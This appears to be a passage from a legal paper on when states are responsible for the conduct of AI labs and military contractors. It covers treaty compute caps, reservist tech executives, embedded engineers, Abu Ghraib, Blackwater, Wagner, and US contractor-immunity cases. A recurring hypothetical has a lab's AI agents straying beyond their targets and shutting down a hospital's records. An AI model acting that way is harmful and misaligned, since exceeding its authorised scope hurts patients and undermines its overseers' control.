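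**The contract orders the run.** The technical specification calls for a model of this type with two trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × 10¹⁴, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, a fifth more than the treaty allows. The contract doesn't mention a compute total, but the lab can't meet the specification without exceeding the cap. The run is therefore attributable to the state as conduct on its instructions, even if no official ever visited the data center. This is true even if nobody in the government calculated the total, because Article 8 does not require the state to know that the conduct it orders is illegal.

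**The contract sets a capability target.** The model must find a certain share of the hidden flaws in a set of test programs by a given date, and the lab may choose the model's size and training data. If the lab decides on a training run above the cap, that would normally be its own conduct, because it might have reached the target with better data or a more efficient training method.

The injured state would have a better case if it could show that officials knew the lab could reach the target only with a run above the cap. Suppose the lab warned them of this, and they replied that the target and the deadline stood. That reply would resemble the order to make a prisoner talk by any means necessary. If officials had approved a training plan that included the compute total, the case would be nearly as strong as if the contract had ordered the run.

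Without such evidence, the injured state would have to prove control. Chen and colleagues say that providing funds or tools is not enough, so it wouldn't matter much that the government had paid for the chips. But the government would probably have effective control if the lab trained the model on a government supercomputer and officials scheduled the run, monitored it and could stop it at any time.

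Part-ownership of the lab could matter too. The International Law Commission cites a case in which an Iranian state oil company seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, tribunals attributed a company's conduct to a state that had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. A government that used its shares in a lab to push through the oversized run could therefore be responsible for it, even if the contract contained only a capability target.

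For a government that wants a forbidden model, the safest course is to order the capability and ask no questions about the method.

If a lab decides on its own to train a model for its commercial customers, and its defense contract has nothing to do with the training run, the run isn't attributable to the state. This is true even if most of the lab's income comes from the Pentagon, because the contras' financial dependence on the United States was not enough to make their conduct attributable to it.

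A general political appeal would not amount to an instruction to carry out a specific act. In 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini called on young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States, and militants then seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that his general call had not authorized that specific operation. Likewise, a president who urged American labs to build the world's most powerful models would not be ordering any particular training run.

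The Pentagon might later buy the finished model. Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct by acknowledging and adopting it as its own, but Chen and colleagues write that approving of the conduct or benefiting from it is not enough. The government would have to accept responsibility for the run clearly and explicitly, at the highest level.

### When a lab goes beyond its instructions

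Suppose the contract orders a smaller run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations, nine-tenths of the cap, but the lab exceeds the cap. The International Law Commission says that a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons generally "does not assume the risk" that they will carry them out unlawfully. In doubtful cases, it asks whether the unlawful conduct was really incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it.

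If faulty chips forced the lab to repeat part of the training, and this pushed its total compute over the cap, the excess was arguably incidental to the run the government had ordered. If the lab doubled the training data to make a better commercial product, it clearly went beyond its instructions, and the excess was its own conduct. Tonkin finds that the word "incidental" helps little when the instructions were ambiguous, so a government that wants the protection of a compute limit should state the limit in the contract.

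The result would be different for a lab with delegated public authority, because Article 7 covers such a lab even when it disobeys instructions. Article 7 does not cover a company whose only link with the state is the act it was instructed to perform. The distinction makes sense because a state that delegates public power takes the risk that the holder will abuse it, while a company that only acts on instructions has no such power to abuse. Ghahremani applies Article 7 to all of a company's conduct once it has any link with the state, which goes further than the Commission's commentary allows.

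Effective control is an exception. If a state controls an operation, the Commission attributes wrongful acts that are part of it to the state, even if the company ignored particular instructions. The state is not responsible for peripheral conduct that escaped its control.

Tonkin advises hiring states to put detailed, lawful rules in the contract and to give clear instructions in the field, so that they are not responsible if a contractor disobeys. But she also treats detailed terms and supervision in the field as evidence of effective control, and a state with effective control would be responsible even if the contractor disobeyed. A government that writes good rules may therefore weaken its defense by supervising the contractor to enforce them.

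Suppose the lab whose AI agents strayed from a telecommunications company's network into a hospital's had no delegated authority, and the agency had told it to stay out of hospitals. If agency officers were watching the agents and could have stopped them at any moment, the agents' shutdown of the hospital's records would probably be the state's act. If the agency had only sent its instructions and waited for the documents, it could argue that the lab had exceeded those instructions. If the lab did have delegated authority, the state would be responsible in both cases.

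## Lab engineers inside the armed forces

An injured state doesn't have to prove instructions or effective control if the engineer who caused the harm belongs to the armed forces, because soldiers' official conduct counts as the state's. Under Statement 7 of the Montreux Document, a contractor belongs to the armed forces if the state has incorporated them into its regular forces or if they are a member of an organized force, group or unit "under a command responsible to the State".

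### What membership requires

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects prisoners of war, covers the members of a state's armed forces but lets each state decide whom to enlist. Statement 7 therefore refers to incorporation under the state's own legislation. Incorporation is usually easy to check because members of the forces have taken an oath and hold a rank.

The phrase about responsible command comes from Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It defines a state's armed forces to include every organized armed group or unit whose command is responsible to the state for its subordinates' conduct. The forces must also have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. A government can't escape this definition by leaving a militia off its official rolls. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Huston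 (2018) describes a similar requirement in the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which armed groups need discipline and command mechanisms like a traditional military chain of command before their members can be lawful combatants.

Under the protocol, and under a 1907 Hague convention that does bind the United States, a state at war is responsible for "all acts" of people who form part of its armed forces. Some lawyers think this includes what soldiers do off duty. For a breach of an AI treaty rather than the laws of war, the ordinary rule would apply, and the state would be responsible only for official conduct.

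Most PMSC staff did not belong to the armed forces in either way. Governments seldom enlisted the guards, drivers and mechanics supplied under contract. The company recruited them, paid them and could fire them. An officer unhappy with a guard usually had to complain to the company or to the official who administered the contract. Working beside soldiers, as the contract interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq did, is not enough to make someone a member of the armed forces.

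The Third Geneva Convention has a separate category for people who accompany the armed forces without belonging to them, such as supply contractors. These people are civilians, but according to the ICRC edition of the Montreux Document, PMSC staff in this category are entitled to prisoner-of-war status if the enemy captures them in a war between states.

Being subject to military discipline is not, alone, a reliable sign that someone belongs to the armed forces. Since 2006, American courts-martial have had jurisdiction over civilians who accompany the forces in the field during many overseas operations, as well as in declared wars. A military court may therefore try a contractor for a crime even though no officer can promote him, reassign him or order him to stay in his job. A tribunal would learn more from who assigns the person's work, who can punish a refusal, and who can end the person's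 service.

### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, also known as the Executive Innovation Corps, a Reserve unit for senior technology executives. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) names its original members as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. All four became lieutenant colonels. On 10 June 2026 the Army added Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group.

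The executives keep their civilian careers and advise senior officers part-time. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that the newest three signed eight-year Reserve contracts and owe at least 112 hours of service a year. They must also pass fitness tests and qualify with weapons. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that members may do their hours remotely.

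The executives are plainly incorporated into the armed forces. While on duty, they take orders from Army superiors and are subject to military law, so the advice they give is the conduct of the United States. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that members of Detachment 201 had joined units "in uniform, not in their civilian capacity" (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026).

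But the Army has incorporated the executives, not their companies. When Bosworth directs Meta's engineers in his civilian job, he acts for Meta. The Army can end his Reserve service and Meta can dismiss him, but neither can remove him from his position with the other. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) notes that Weil had left OpenAI by June 2026, but he was still one of the unit's seven members.

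Attribution is difficult when an officer mixes his military and company roles. Suppose a reserve officer on duty orders engineers at his own company to copy a foreign firm's data for an Army project. His order is an act of the state, and the engineers who obey it act on the state's instructions under Article 8. If he gives the same order as their employer, to help the company win customers, both the order and the copying are private. A tribunal would have to determine which role he was acting in, and the engineers themselves might not know.

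The Army's ethics rules make such a mixture less likely. Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, and the law bars them from choosing vendors. Lawyers review each task before a member starts it. Miller said Sankar could not deal with any AI program in his Reserve role. The Army adopted these safeguards to prevent conflicts of interest, but they would also help a government show that an executive's work for his company was private. They would not protect the government if a member broke the rules while acting as an officer, because Article 7 covers soldiers who exceed their authority.

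So far, Detachment 201 has probably changed very little about attribution for frontier labs. Its published work is advice on subjects such as munitions supply chains and using self-driving car technology in aerial and maritime robots. In its 2026 list, the Army doesn't describe anyone as a current employee of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI.

Programs for people who build systems themselves could matter more. According to Task & Purpose, the Army now also commissions technologists with three to five years' experience as lieutenants and captains, who may serve in operational units. Harper (2026) reports in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* that the Navy is starting an innovation unit with 15 existing reservists who work in Silicon Valley and ten founders and chief executives. About 300 people applied for the ten places. If a lab engineer with such a commission adapted a model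 while on duty, the adaptation would be the state's own work.

A government could go further and enlist a lab's whole support team. Britain has had such a scheme, called sponsored reserves, since 1996. A contractor's employees join the reserves and do their usual jobs in uniform when the military calls them up. If a lab accepted such terms, an injured state would no longer have to show a separate order for each thing the team did on duty.

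### OpenAI's engineers at combatant commands

Under the February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, the engineers remain civilians. The Intercept reports that they are to help government employees install and use the company's system and may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These headquarters run American military operations in a region or a field such as transport, and they include Central Command, which ran the war in Iran. Biddle confirms that OpenAI signed this amendment, so the dispute over the wording of an earlier version doesn't affect the clause on engineers.

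OpenAI calls these employees "forward-deployed" engineers in its post about the agreement. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by thezvi, says that Anthropic had them too and that they could monitor users' queries. That is hard to reconcile with the California court's finding that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, unless cleared engineers on site could see things that staff in the company's own offices could not.

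The public wording of OpenAI's clause doesn't enlist anyone, so the engineers are not incorporated into the regular forces. It is less clear whether they serve under a responsible command, because the public wording doesn't specify who assigns their work or who may discipline them, though the redacted section on oversight might. Under an ordinary service contract, OpenAI would decide their pay and promotion and could recall them, while the military could send them home but not fire them.

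The Montreux Document's good practices recommend that a hiring state keep the right to veto or remove individual contractors, but that right is not command. The state needs it because the contractors work for someone else, whereas a colonel can reassign a sergeant without a contract clause.

Day-to-day work in a headquarters can still look much like military service. When the war in Iran began, US Transportation Command moved data scientists and engineers onto the floor of its operations center. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that operations staff brought them problems and that their chief wanted a working prototype within 24 hours. The specialists built about 33 apps in two weeks. They came from the command's own analysis center, so their work was the state's in any case.

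OpenAI's engineers would not become members of the command by sitting in the same room and taking requests in the same way. Each request might still be an instruction under Article 8, but such an instruction would not cover an engineer who copied military data on his own initiative to improve OpenAI's commercial models. If he were a member of the armed forces, whether his conduct counted as the state's would depend on whether he had acted in his official capacity.

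The engineers could become part of the armed forces without taking an oath. Suppose a command puts them in a permanent targeting team under a colonel who sets their shifts, gives them orders and punishes refusals, and OpenAI gives up the right to recall them. OpenAI would then do little more than pay them, and an injured state could argue that they belonged to a unit under a command responsible to the United States. Their being unarmed would not matter much, since armies also include many clerks and mechanics. A tribunal might still hesitate, because Article 43 was written with armed groups in mind, not two or three specialists at a headquarters.

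Criminal law can treat both the officer and the lab's manager as the engineer's superior. Under Statement 27 of the Montreux Document, either may be liable for crimes by PMSC staff under their effective authority and control if they fail to exercise that control properly. A contract alone does not create this liability. The rule concerns the guilt of individual superiors, so convicting the officer would not prove that the engineer belonged to the armed forces.

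### IBM's staff in the Vietnam War

Companies sent computer specialists to war long before frontier labs existed. Mouratidi writes in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* that IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military. The military used IBM's computing power for targeting.

On that description, the IBM staff were much more like OpenAI's engineers than like the officers of Detachment 201. Their employer had assigned them to keep the customer's machines working. If IBM decided who went and could call them home, they were civilians accompanying the forces, even if the military relied on them heavily. A programmer who took orders from an officer every day would raise the same problem as an OpenAI engineer in an operations center.

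Mouratidi, a doctoral candidate at the Swedish Defence University, thinks AI brings company staff into military structures more routinely than earlier technology did. Someone has to monitor a model's performance, collect users' feedback and retrain the model as the conflict changes. Some governments would prefer to take over all maintenance after buying a system, but admit that they lack the expertise. This makes long postings more likely, and officers are then more likely to get used to treating the lab's engineers as their own staff. A long posting doesn't change an engineer's legal position unless authority over the engineer also changes.

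### Maintenance from the lab's offices

An engineer who maintains a military model from the lab's own offices is further from membership in the armed forces, but distance is not the reason. An Air Force pilot who flies a drone over another continent from a base in Nevada is a member, as is a Detachment 201 officer who does his Reserve hours at home, while an OpenAI engineer working inside an operations center may not be.

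The remote engineer remains outside the armed forces because the lab's managers give the orders. OpenAI writes that it retains "full discretion" over its safety software, including the classifiers, which are programs it runs and updates to check for forbidden uses. If that is accurate, an officer who wants a classifier switched off has to ask OpenAI, which may refuse. The Pentagon could then complain, renegotiate or perhaps end the contract, but it couldn't discipline the engineer. Maintenance on these terms fits neither form of membership, so an injured state would have to show that the Pentagon had ordered a particular change or that the engineer was exercising public power.

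### When an engineer may become a target

Whether the enemy may attack an engineer is a separate question from whether the state is responsible for the engineer's conduct. Under Statement 25, civilian contractors are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they directly participate in hostilities". An engineer who joins an attack on his own initiative may lose that protection without the state becoming responsible for what he did. If an engineer in California retrains a model on the Pentagon's instructions, the retraining counts as the state's conduct, but it is probably too remote from any attack for him to lose his protection.

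Soldiers have no such protection. Under the *Department of Defense Law of War Manual* (2015), the enemy may attack combatants even while they sleep or queue for a meal, unless they are out of the fight, for example because they have surrendered. This would apply to Detachment 201's members at least while they are on duty in a war. Miller called them "deployable assets" who were willing to get shot at.

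Whether civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities depends largely on how directly their work causes harm. The ICRC's guidance normally requires the harm to follow in one causal step, or the work to be an integral part of a coordinated military operation that directly causes it. The Pentagon does not accept the guidance as a whole, and *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two approaches. Mouratidi doubts that maintaining existing equipment meets the ICRC's stricter standard. Even on a broader reading, she thinks only forward-deployed engineers could plausibly be taking a direct part.

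An engineer who restores a failed server at Central Command is probably still protected from attack. If the same engineer runs the model on live drone video to find a convoy that aircraft are waiting to bomb, he is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. Many cases lie between these two. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records disagreement among its experts over whether a person takes a direct part by supplying malicious software, knowing that it will be used in attacks but not against whom. The Montreux Document advises governments to consider the risk that contractors will take a direct part in hostilities before deciding which services to contract out.

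Engineers who keep their protection may still be in danger because of where they work. A data center that supports military operations can become a lawful target, and Mouratidi notes that Iran has attacked Amazon data centers, apparently because of the company's role in American and Israeli targeting. Staff inside remain civilians, and an attacker must weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage of destroying the building.

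## What happened when contractors broke the law

Courts have rarely ruled on whether a military contractor's conduct counts as the state's. Victims have mostly sued the company, because a government is usually immune in its own courts unless it agrees to be sued. Judges have then had to decide whether the company shares the government's protection. Their rulings are still useful, because a company that claims this protection usually has to show what the government told it to do.

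### Interrogators and translators at Abu Ghraib

After invading Iraq in 2003, the US military ran Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad. The military was short of interrogators, so it hired some from CACI, a Virginia company. Another American company, Titan, supplied translators. The fullest recent account of CACI's work is in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), an opinion that the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, issued in March and later withdrew. CACI worried that many of the people it was sending weren't qualified. They began arriving in September 2003, and between October and December CACI staff and soldiers abused detainees.

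The three Iraqis whose case reached a verdict said that CACI interrogators had conspired with military police, who "softened up" prisoners for questioning through sexual assault, dog attacks, stress positions and threats. The three did not claim that any CACI interrogator had attacked them. One of the generals who investigated the prison concluded that CACI's assistant site lead had given the police instructions and knew that these "equated to physical abuse".

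CACI's contract order put the interrogators "under the direction and control" of the military intelligence chain of command, and an organization chart placed them in mixed teams that reported to a soldier. But the Fourth Circuit found evidence of a "command vacuum" in which the Army supervised the contractors poorly and contractors directed military police.

The military police's acts were the conduct of the United States under Article 4, whoever had suggested them. The contract interrogators' conduct is harder to classify. Under Article 5, Iraq could argue that questioning prisoners in a military prison is an exercise of public power, and the Army's poor supervision would not be a defense. Under Article 8, that poor supervision would weaken Iraq's case, because effective control requires more than a formal chain of command. No court has decided whether the United States is responsible for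 the contractors' conduct, and Maddocks treats the question as open.

Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over Abu Ghraib, but prosecutors charged nobody from CACI or Titan. In 2012 Titan's successor settled with 71 former detainees for $5.28 million.

In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit had already dismissed another group of detainees' claims against both companies, mainly because it thought ordinary injury law should not apply to contractors working in combat under military command. The detainees had been unwilling to call the contractors state actors. Doing so would have strengthened their claim under international law but also helped the companies argue that they shared the government's immunity.

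The case against CACI began in 2008 and lasted 18 years. The first jury, in 2024, could not reach a verdict. In November of that year, a second jury found the company liable for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded the three men who sued $42 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 by two votes to one.

The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts. In June 2026, in *Cisco v. Doe*, the Supreme Court held that judges may not create new claims under it for violations of international norms. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases* (2026), the men replied that CACI's conduct resembled piracy, which the statute may still cover. On 28 August, the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument and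 reversed the verdict, without finding that the jury had been wrong about what happened in the prison. It ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

CACI had also sued the United States, asking it to cover anything the company had to pay. The government pleaded sovereign immunity. The trial judge said she was "struggling with the concept" that immunity could protect any government against claims of this kind, but she dismissed CACI's claim because the company had signed a settlement with the government. In March the appeals court held that the United States was immune, and in August it dismissed the claim as moot. No court in the case decided whether the interrogators' conduct was also the conduct of the United States.

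### The shootings at Nisour Square

Blackwater guarded American diplomats in Baghdad under a State Department contract. On 16 September 2007 its guards opened fire on traffic in Nisour Square and killed 17 Iraqis. The FBI concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified. Iraqi courts could not try the guards, because an order left over from the occupation protected contractors from Iraqi legal process for acts under their contracts.

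An American jury convicted four guards in 2014, one of murder and three of manslaughter. An appeals court overturned the murder conviction, but a jury convicted that guard again in 2018. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020. Blackwater settled the victims' lawsuits, so no civil court decided who was responsible.

To bring the criminal case, prosecutors had to connect the guards with the Pentagon, because the statute they used covered other agencies' contractors only if their jobs supported the Pentagon's mission. They argued successfully that guarding diplomats did so. That admission helps show that Blackwater's work was governmental, but supporting a mission is much less than acting on the government's instructions.

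Iraq's best argument would have been under Article 5. The guards were carrying weapons in a war zone to protect American officials, under a contract with the American government. If that was an exercise of public power, Article 7 would have prevented the United States from arguing in its defense that its rules allowed deadly force only against an imminent threat. Article 8 would have been much harder to use, since nobody in the government had ordered the guards to shoot.

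The American embassy offered the families condolence payments, which are not an admission of legal responsibility. The pardons also did not make the shooting an act of the United States under Article 11, because the United States spared the guards further punishment without adopting their conduct as its own.

### Wagner in Mali

Wagner was a Russian company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries while the Kremlin denied any connection to it. Mali's military government hired it in late 2021, reportedly for $10 million a month. UN investigators concluded that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. After Wagner's brief mutiny in June 2023, President Putin said that Russia had paid the group more than 86 billion rubles (about $1 billion).

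Victims have taken claims to human rights bodies. Wagner fighters allegedly tortured and killed a Syrian man in 2017. His brother asked Russian investigators to act, and when they did not, he applied to the European Court of Human Rights in 2022. In 2025 human rights groups brought a case against Mali before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights over abuses by its army and Wagner. Lindsay Freeman and Amanda Ghahremani, who examined the question the same year, cite no ruling that attributes Wagner's conduct in Mali to either Mali or Russia.

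Both authors think Mali is more likely than Russia to be responsible. Mali's contracts may have given Wagner public power to carry out military operations, and Wagner and Malian forces fought together, sometimes under Malian command. The evidence against Russia is mostly financial. No public evidence shows that Moscow directed particular operations in Mali, and Russian law forbids private military companies, so it is hard to argue that the law empowered Wagner. A tribunal might be less strict on that last point, because a strict reading would let Russia benefit from ignoring its own ban.

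Putin's statement about the money doesn't settle the matter either, because paying a group is different from adopting its conduct in Mali. Mali took credit for joint operations, but in 2023 its foreign minister told the UN that no foreign force was taking part in the fighting.

After Wagner's leader died in August 2023, Russia created Africa Corps within its defense ministry to take over the group's work in Africa. By some estimates, 75 to 80 percent of its members came from Wagner. Freeman and Ghahremani see a strong argument that Africa Corps is a de facto organ of Russia, even though people still refer to it as a company. Men who had been private contractors may therefore have become part of the Russian state while doing the same work in the same country. That change would not make Russia responsible for what they had done earlier.

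Mali could be responsible too, because the Articles allow the same act to be attributed to more than one state. But if Russia lent Africa Corps to Mali, and the force acted for Mali under its exclusive direction, only Mali would be responsible.

If a government moved a frontier lab into its defense ministry, it would likewise be responsible for the lab's official work from that day on, including training runs that nobody in the ministry had ordered.

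### Whether any court has found effective control

Maddocks wrote in 2019 that no court had found effective control. The most important judgment to check this against is the European Court of Human Rights' July 2025 ruling in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. The case covered the conflict in eastern Ukraine from 2014, the full-scale invasion of 2022 and the shooting down of flight MH17, according to the Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights*.

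The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the court found Russia in "effective control" of the self-proclaimed separatist republics in Donetsk and Luhansk from 2014. The court uses the phrase to mean control over territory, as a test of whether a state owes human rights duties to the people living there. Under Article 8, the phrase means control over a particular operation, so the judgment does not supply the finding that was missing.

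The court attributed the separatists' acts to Russia on a different ground, finding that the separatists were de facto organs of the Russian state. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice reserved that status for groups that depend completely on a state and are merely its instrument. Once a group qualifies, an injured state doesn't have to prove instructions or control for each operation. A frontier lab with its own investors, managers and commercial customers would be very unlikely to qualify.

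The finding also went unopposed because, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), Russia took no part in the merits stage of the case.

An earlier ruling by the same court comes closer to Article 8. In 2021 it found that the two men who poisoned the Russian defector Alexander Litvinenko in London had acted as agents of Russia. Neither was a serving official, and one ran a private security business. The judges had no written order to rely on, so they pointed to the rare radioactive poison, the men's lack of a personal motive, and Russia's failure to provide evidence that might have contradicted the accusation.

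The Litvinenko ruling reads more like a finding that Russia sent the men than a finding that its officials controlled the whole operation. Maddocks's observation therefore seems to hold for effective control in the strict sense. But the ruling also suggests that an injured state may sometimes prove a link without seeing the order, which matters for secret AI contracts.

### How American contractors claim the government's protection

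The oldest defense comes from *Yearsley*, a 1940 Supreme Court case. A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of some landowners' property. The court held that a contractor is not liable for work the government authorized, unless the contractor exceeded its authority or the government had no power to grant that authority.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that *Yearsley*, which contractors had hoped would spare them a trial, "provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, 2026). The case involved GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees had sued GEO, saying it forced them to work and paid some of them a dollar a day. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO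 $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* reports that the trial court rejected GEO's defense because the immigration agency had not explicitly required those labor policies. The Supreme Court's ruling meant that GEO could not appeal that decision immediately.

International law could treat the same facts very differently. A company that holds detainees for the government is close to the International Law Commission's example of delegated authority. If a detainee's home country complained, the United States would gain little by replying that it had never required the labor policies.

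Military contractors have another argument, based on the Federal Tort Claims Act. That law lets people sue the United States over certain wrongs by its employees, but not over the "combatant activities" of its forces in wartime. The exception doesn't apply to contractors, but in *Saleh* the D.C. Circuit reasoned that lawsuits against contractors under military command would defeat the exception's purpose. The Fourth Circuit later agreed.

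The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up on the base, killing five people and wounding 17. One of the wounded, a soldier named Winston Hencely, sued Fluor for negligence. The Army had told contractors to hire Afghans and had approved Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But it had also required Fluor to watch and escort him. Army investigators found that Fluor had let him borrow tools he didn't need, which he used to make the bomb, and had let him walk around the base freely.

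The court held, by six votes to three, that the combatant-activities exception did not block Hencely's claims, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's alleged negligence. Even if the exception protects some contractors, it can do so only where the conduct "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that a jury might end up judging the Army's decision to let Nayeb onto the base. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that the ruling also overrides the tests other appeals courts had used, including the D.C. Circuit's.

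### Whether the contractor's plea is evidence against the state

After *Hencely*, a contractor's defense in an American court looks much like an injured state's case under Article 8, because both need proof that the government was behind the particular act. CACI failed to provide that proof in March 2026. The Fourth Circuit said that work within the "thematic umbrella" of a contract was not enough, and that CACI had never argued the government authorized the specific conduct at issue.

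If a court did accept such a defense, an injured state would have excellent evidence in the finding by one of the hiring state's own courts that the government authorized the act. That finding would not bind an international tribunal, but the hiring government would have trouble explaining it away. The two states could still dispute whether officials had ordered the act or merely permitted it.

The plea alone is much weaker evidence, because the company makes it to avoid paying damages and American procedure lets a defendant argue inconsistent positions. CACI said both that its interrogators had worked under Army control and that nobody had abused the plaintiffs in their interrogations. The Fourth Circuit expressly declined to treat CACI's defense arguments as an admission.

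The documents that come out during the case may be more useful than the plea. In a written answer used as an exhibit in CACI's trial, the United States said that in one interrogation the CACI interrogators "were subject to the direction of the military chain of command", starting with an Army sergeant or other noncommissioned officer. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice gave special weight to statements by senior officials against their own state's interests. The answer in CACI's trial would probably count for less than a minister's statement, and it contains no statement that the Army ordered any abuse. But it would help to show that soldiers controlled the operation in which the alleged abuse took place, if other evidence confirmed that they had control in practice.

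If the contractor's defense fails, the state may still be responsible. A company with delegated authority that ignores its orders loses the protection of *Yearsley*, but Article 7 still attributes its conduct to the state. If an official orders an act that American law gave him no power to order, the company may be liable because the authorization was invalid, but it was still acting on the state's instructions.

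A government that pleads immunity isn't necessarily denying that a contractor's conduct is attributable to it. In its brief in the CACI case, the United States (2025) argued that no statute expressly waived its immunity from the company's claims. That argument concerns which claims an American court may hear and leaves open whether the abuse counts as the state's conduct under international law.

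### What an AI lab would have to plead

The defense available to a lab depends on whether someone sues over the model it supplied or over something it did for the government.

The main precedent for products is *Boyle*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned. His father claimed he drowned because the helicopter's escape hatch opened the wrong way. The manufacturer had a defense if the government had approved precise specifications, the helicopter met them, and the company had warned the government about their dangers. The Court explained in *Hencely* that this defense generally doesn't cover stock models or alleged defects that the specifications don't address.

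This hurts a lab that sells the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model. Suppose the model is driving an Army truck when the camera fails, and the truck keeps going and kills a bystander. The bystander's family sues the lab, arguing that the model should have stopped. The lab would have to show that the Pentagon had approved a specification requiring the model to keep driving in those conditions. A general demand for reliable driving would not be enough. The court compared contracts with such general demands to an order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it.

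The lab would also have to prove that the model conformed to the specification, which is harder for a trained model than for a hatch. Test results would help, but the Pentagon's tests might not have included a failed camera. And if the lab had known about the danger and kept quiet, it would lose the defense.

If the lab had warned the Pentagon and officials had insisted on the design anyway, the same correspondence would help another state whose citizens the truck had killed, because it would show that the government knew the risk when it chose the dangerous behavior.

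A lab that operates its own AI agents for an agency would rely on *Yearsley* instead. It would have to plead that the agency authorized the specific intrusion and had the legal power to do so. If the agents went beyond their targets and shut down a hospital's records, the lab would probably lose this defense. The state could also be responsible for the same act if the lab was exercising delegated authority. The lab might then owe damages in an American court while its government owed reparation to the hospital's country.

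When a claim arises from combat, the lab would have to connect it to a military decision. If officers used the lab's model to choose a target and bombed a school, the lab could argue that the military made the choice. That argument would be much weaker if the claim were that the lab had carelessly trained the model on old maps, unless the military had told it to use them.

Secrecy could prevent a lab from proving any of this. In the CACI case, the government withheld interrogators' identities and detailed interrogation plans, and some witnesses testified by telephone under pseudonyms. The Fourth Circuit thought CACI could still defend itself. A lab whose only proof is a classified order might not be able to, and an injured state would have no access to the order.

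Congress could spare labs these difficulties by passing a law to protect them, as it has done for contractors in the atomic weapons testing program. Labs would then no longer have to prove in court what the government had ordered, so less of the evidence that an injured state needs would become public.

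## Where AI labs differ from military contractors

The Montreux Document was written with guards, interrogators and mechanics in mind, whereas a frontier lab mostly supplies software. The lab makes its main decisions long before a war, it can train a model to refuse requests, and it can't fully predict what the model will do. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility for a lab's conduct could use any of these differences to argue that military contractors are the wrong precedent.

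### The comparison with arms manufacturers

The government's lawyers might compare the lab to a missile manufacturer. The manufacturer designs, tests and sells the missile, and the army decides when to fire it. The attack is an act of the state, but lawyers rarely treat the engineers who designed the guidance system as acting for the state, even if the army is the company's only customer. A lab seems to be in the same position if it delivers a model it can't change afterwards, as Anthropic did, according to the California court.

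Mouratidi replies that buying military AI is more like buying a service than a product, which makes labs more like military contractors. The models that armed forces use today are generally "frozen", meaning they don't learn while in use, so people have to keep retraining them as a conflict changes. As a result, armed forces now often buy a basic version and have the company keep improving it, whereas they used to give the company fixed requirements to meet. This brings the company's staff into regular contact with soldiers.

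A lab's continuing contact with officials doesn't by itself make its conduct the state's. Aircraft makers also sell years of maintenance, and army caterers sell only a service, yet neither normally acts for the state. A long service relationship matters because it gives officials more chances to issue instructions. A missile maker may work from one specification for a decade, while a lab may get a request every week to retrain its model on certain images or to remove a certain refusal. The injured state still has to find the request that led to the harm. The comparison with arms makers is therefore stronger for a lab that hands over a finished model and hears little more about it than for one that runs the model on its own servers and retrains it whenever officers ask.

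An arms maker's conduct can also be attributed to the state. Suppose a treaty limits the size of warships, and a navy orders a larger one from a private shipyard. The shipyard would be acting on the state's instructions, as would a lab whose government contract specified a forbidden training run. Attribution seldom comes up for arms makers, probably because making weapons is usually lawful and most of the harm comes from soldiers using them. An AI treaty might forbid making certain models, and the maker's link to the state would then matter much more.

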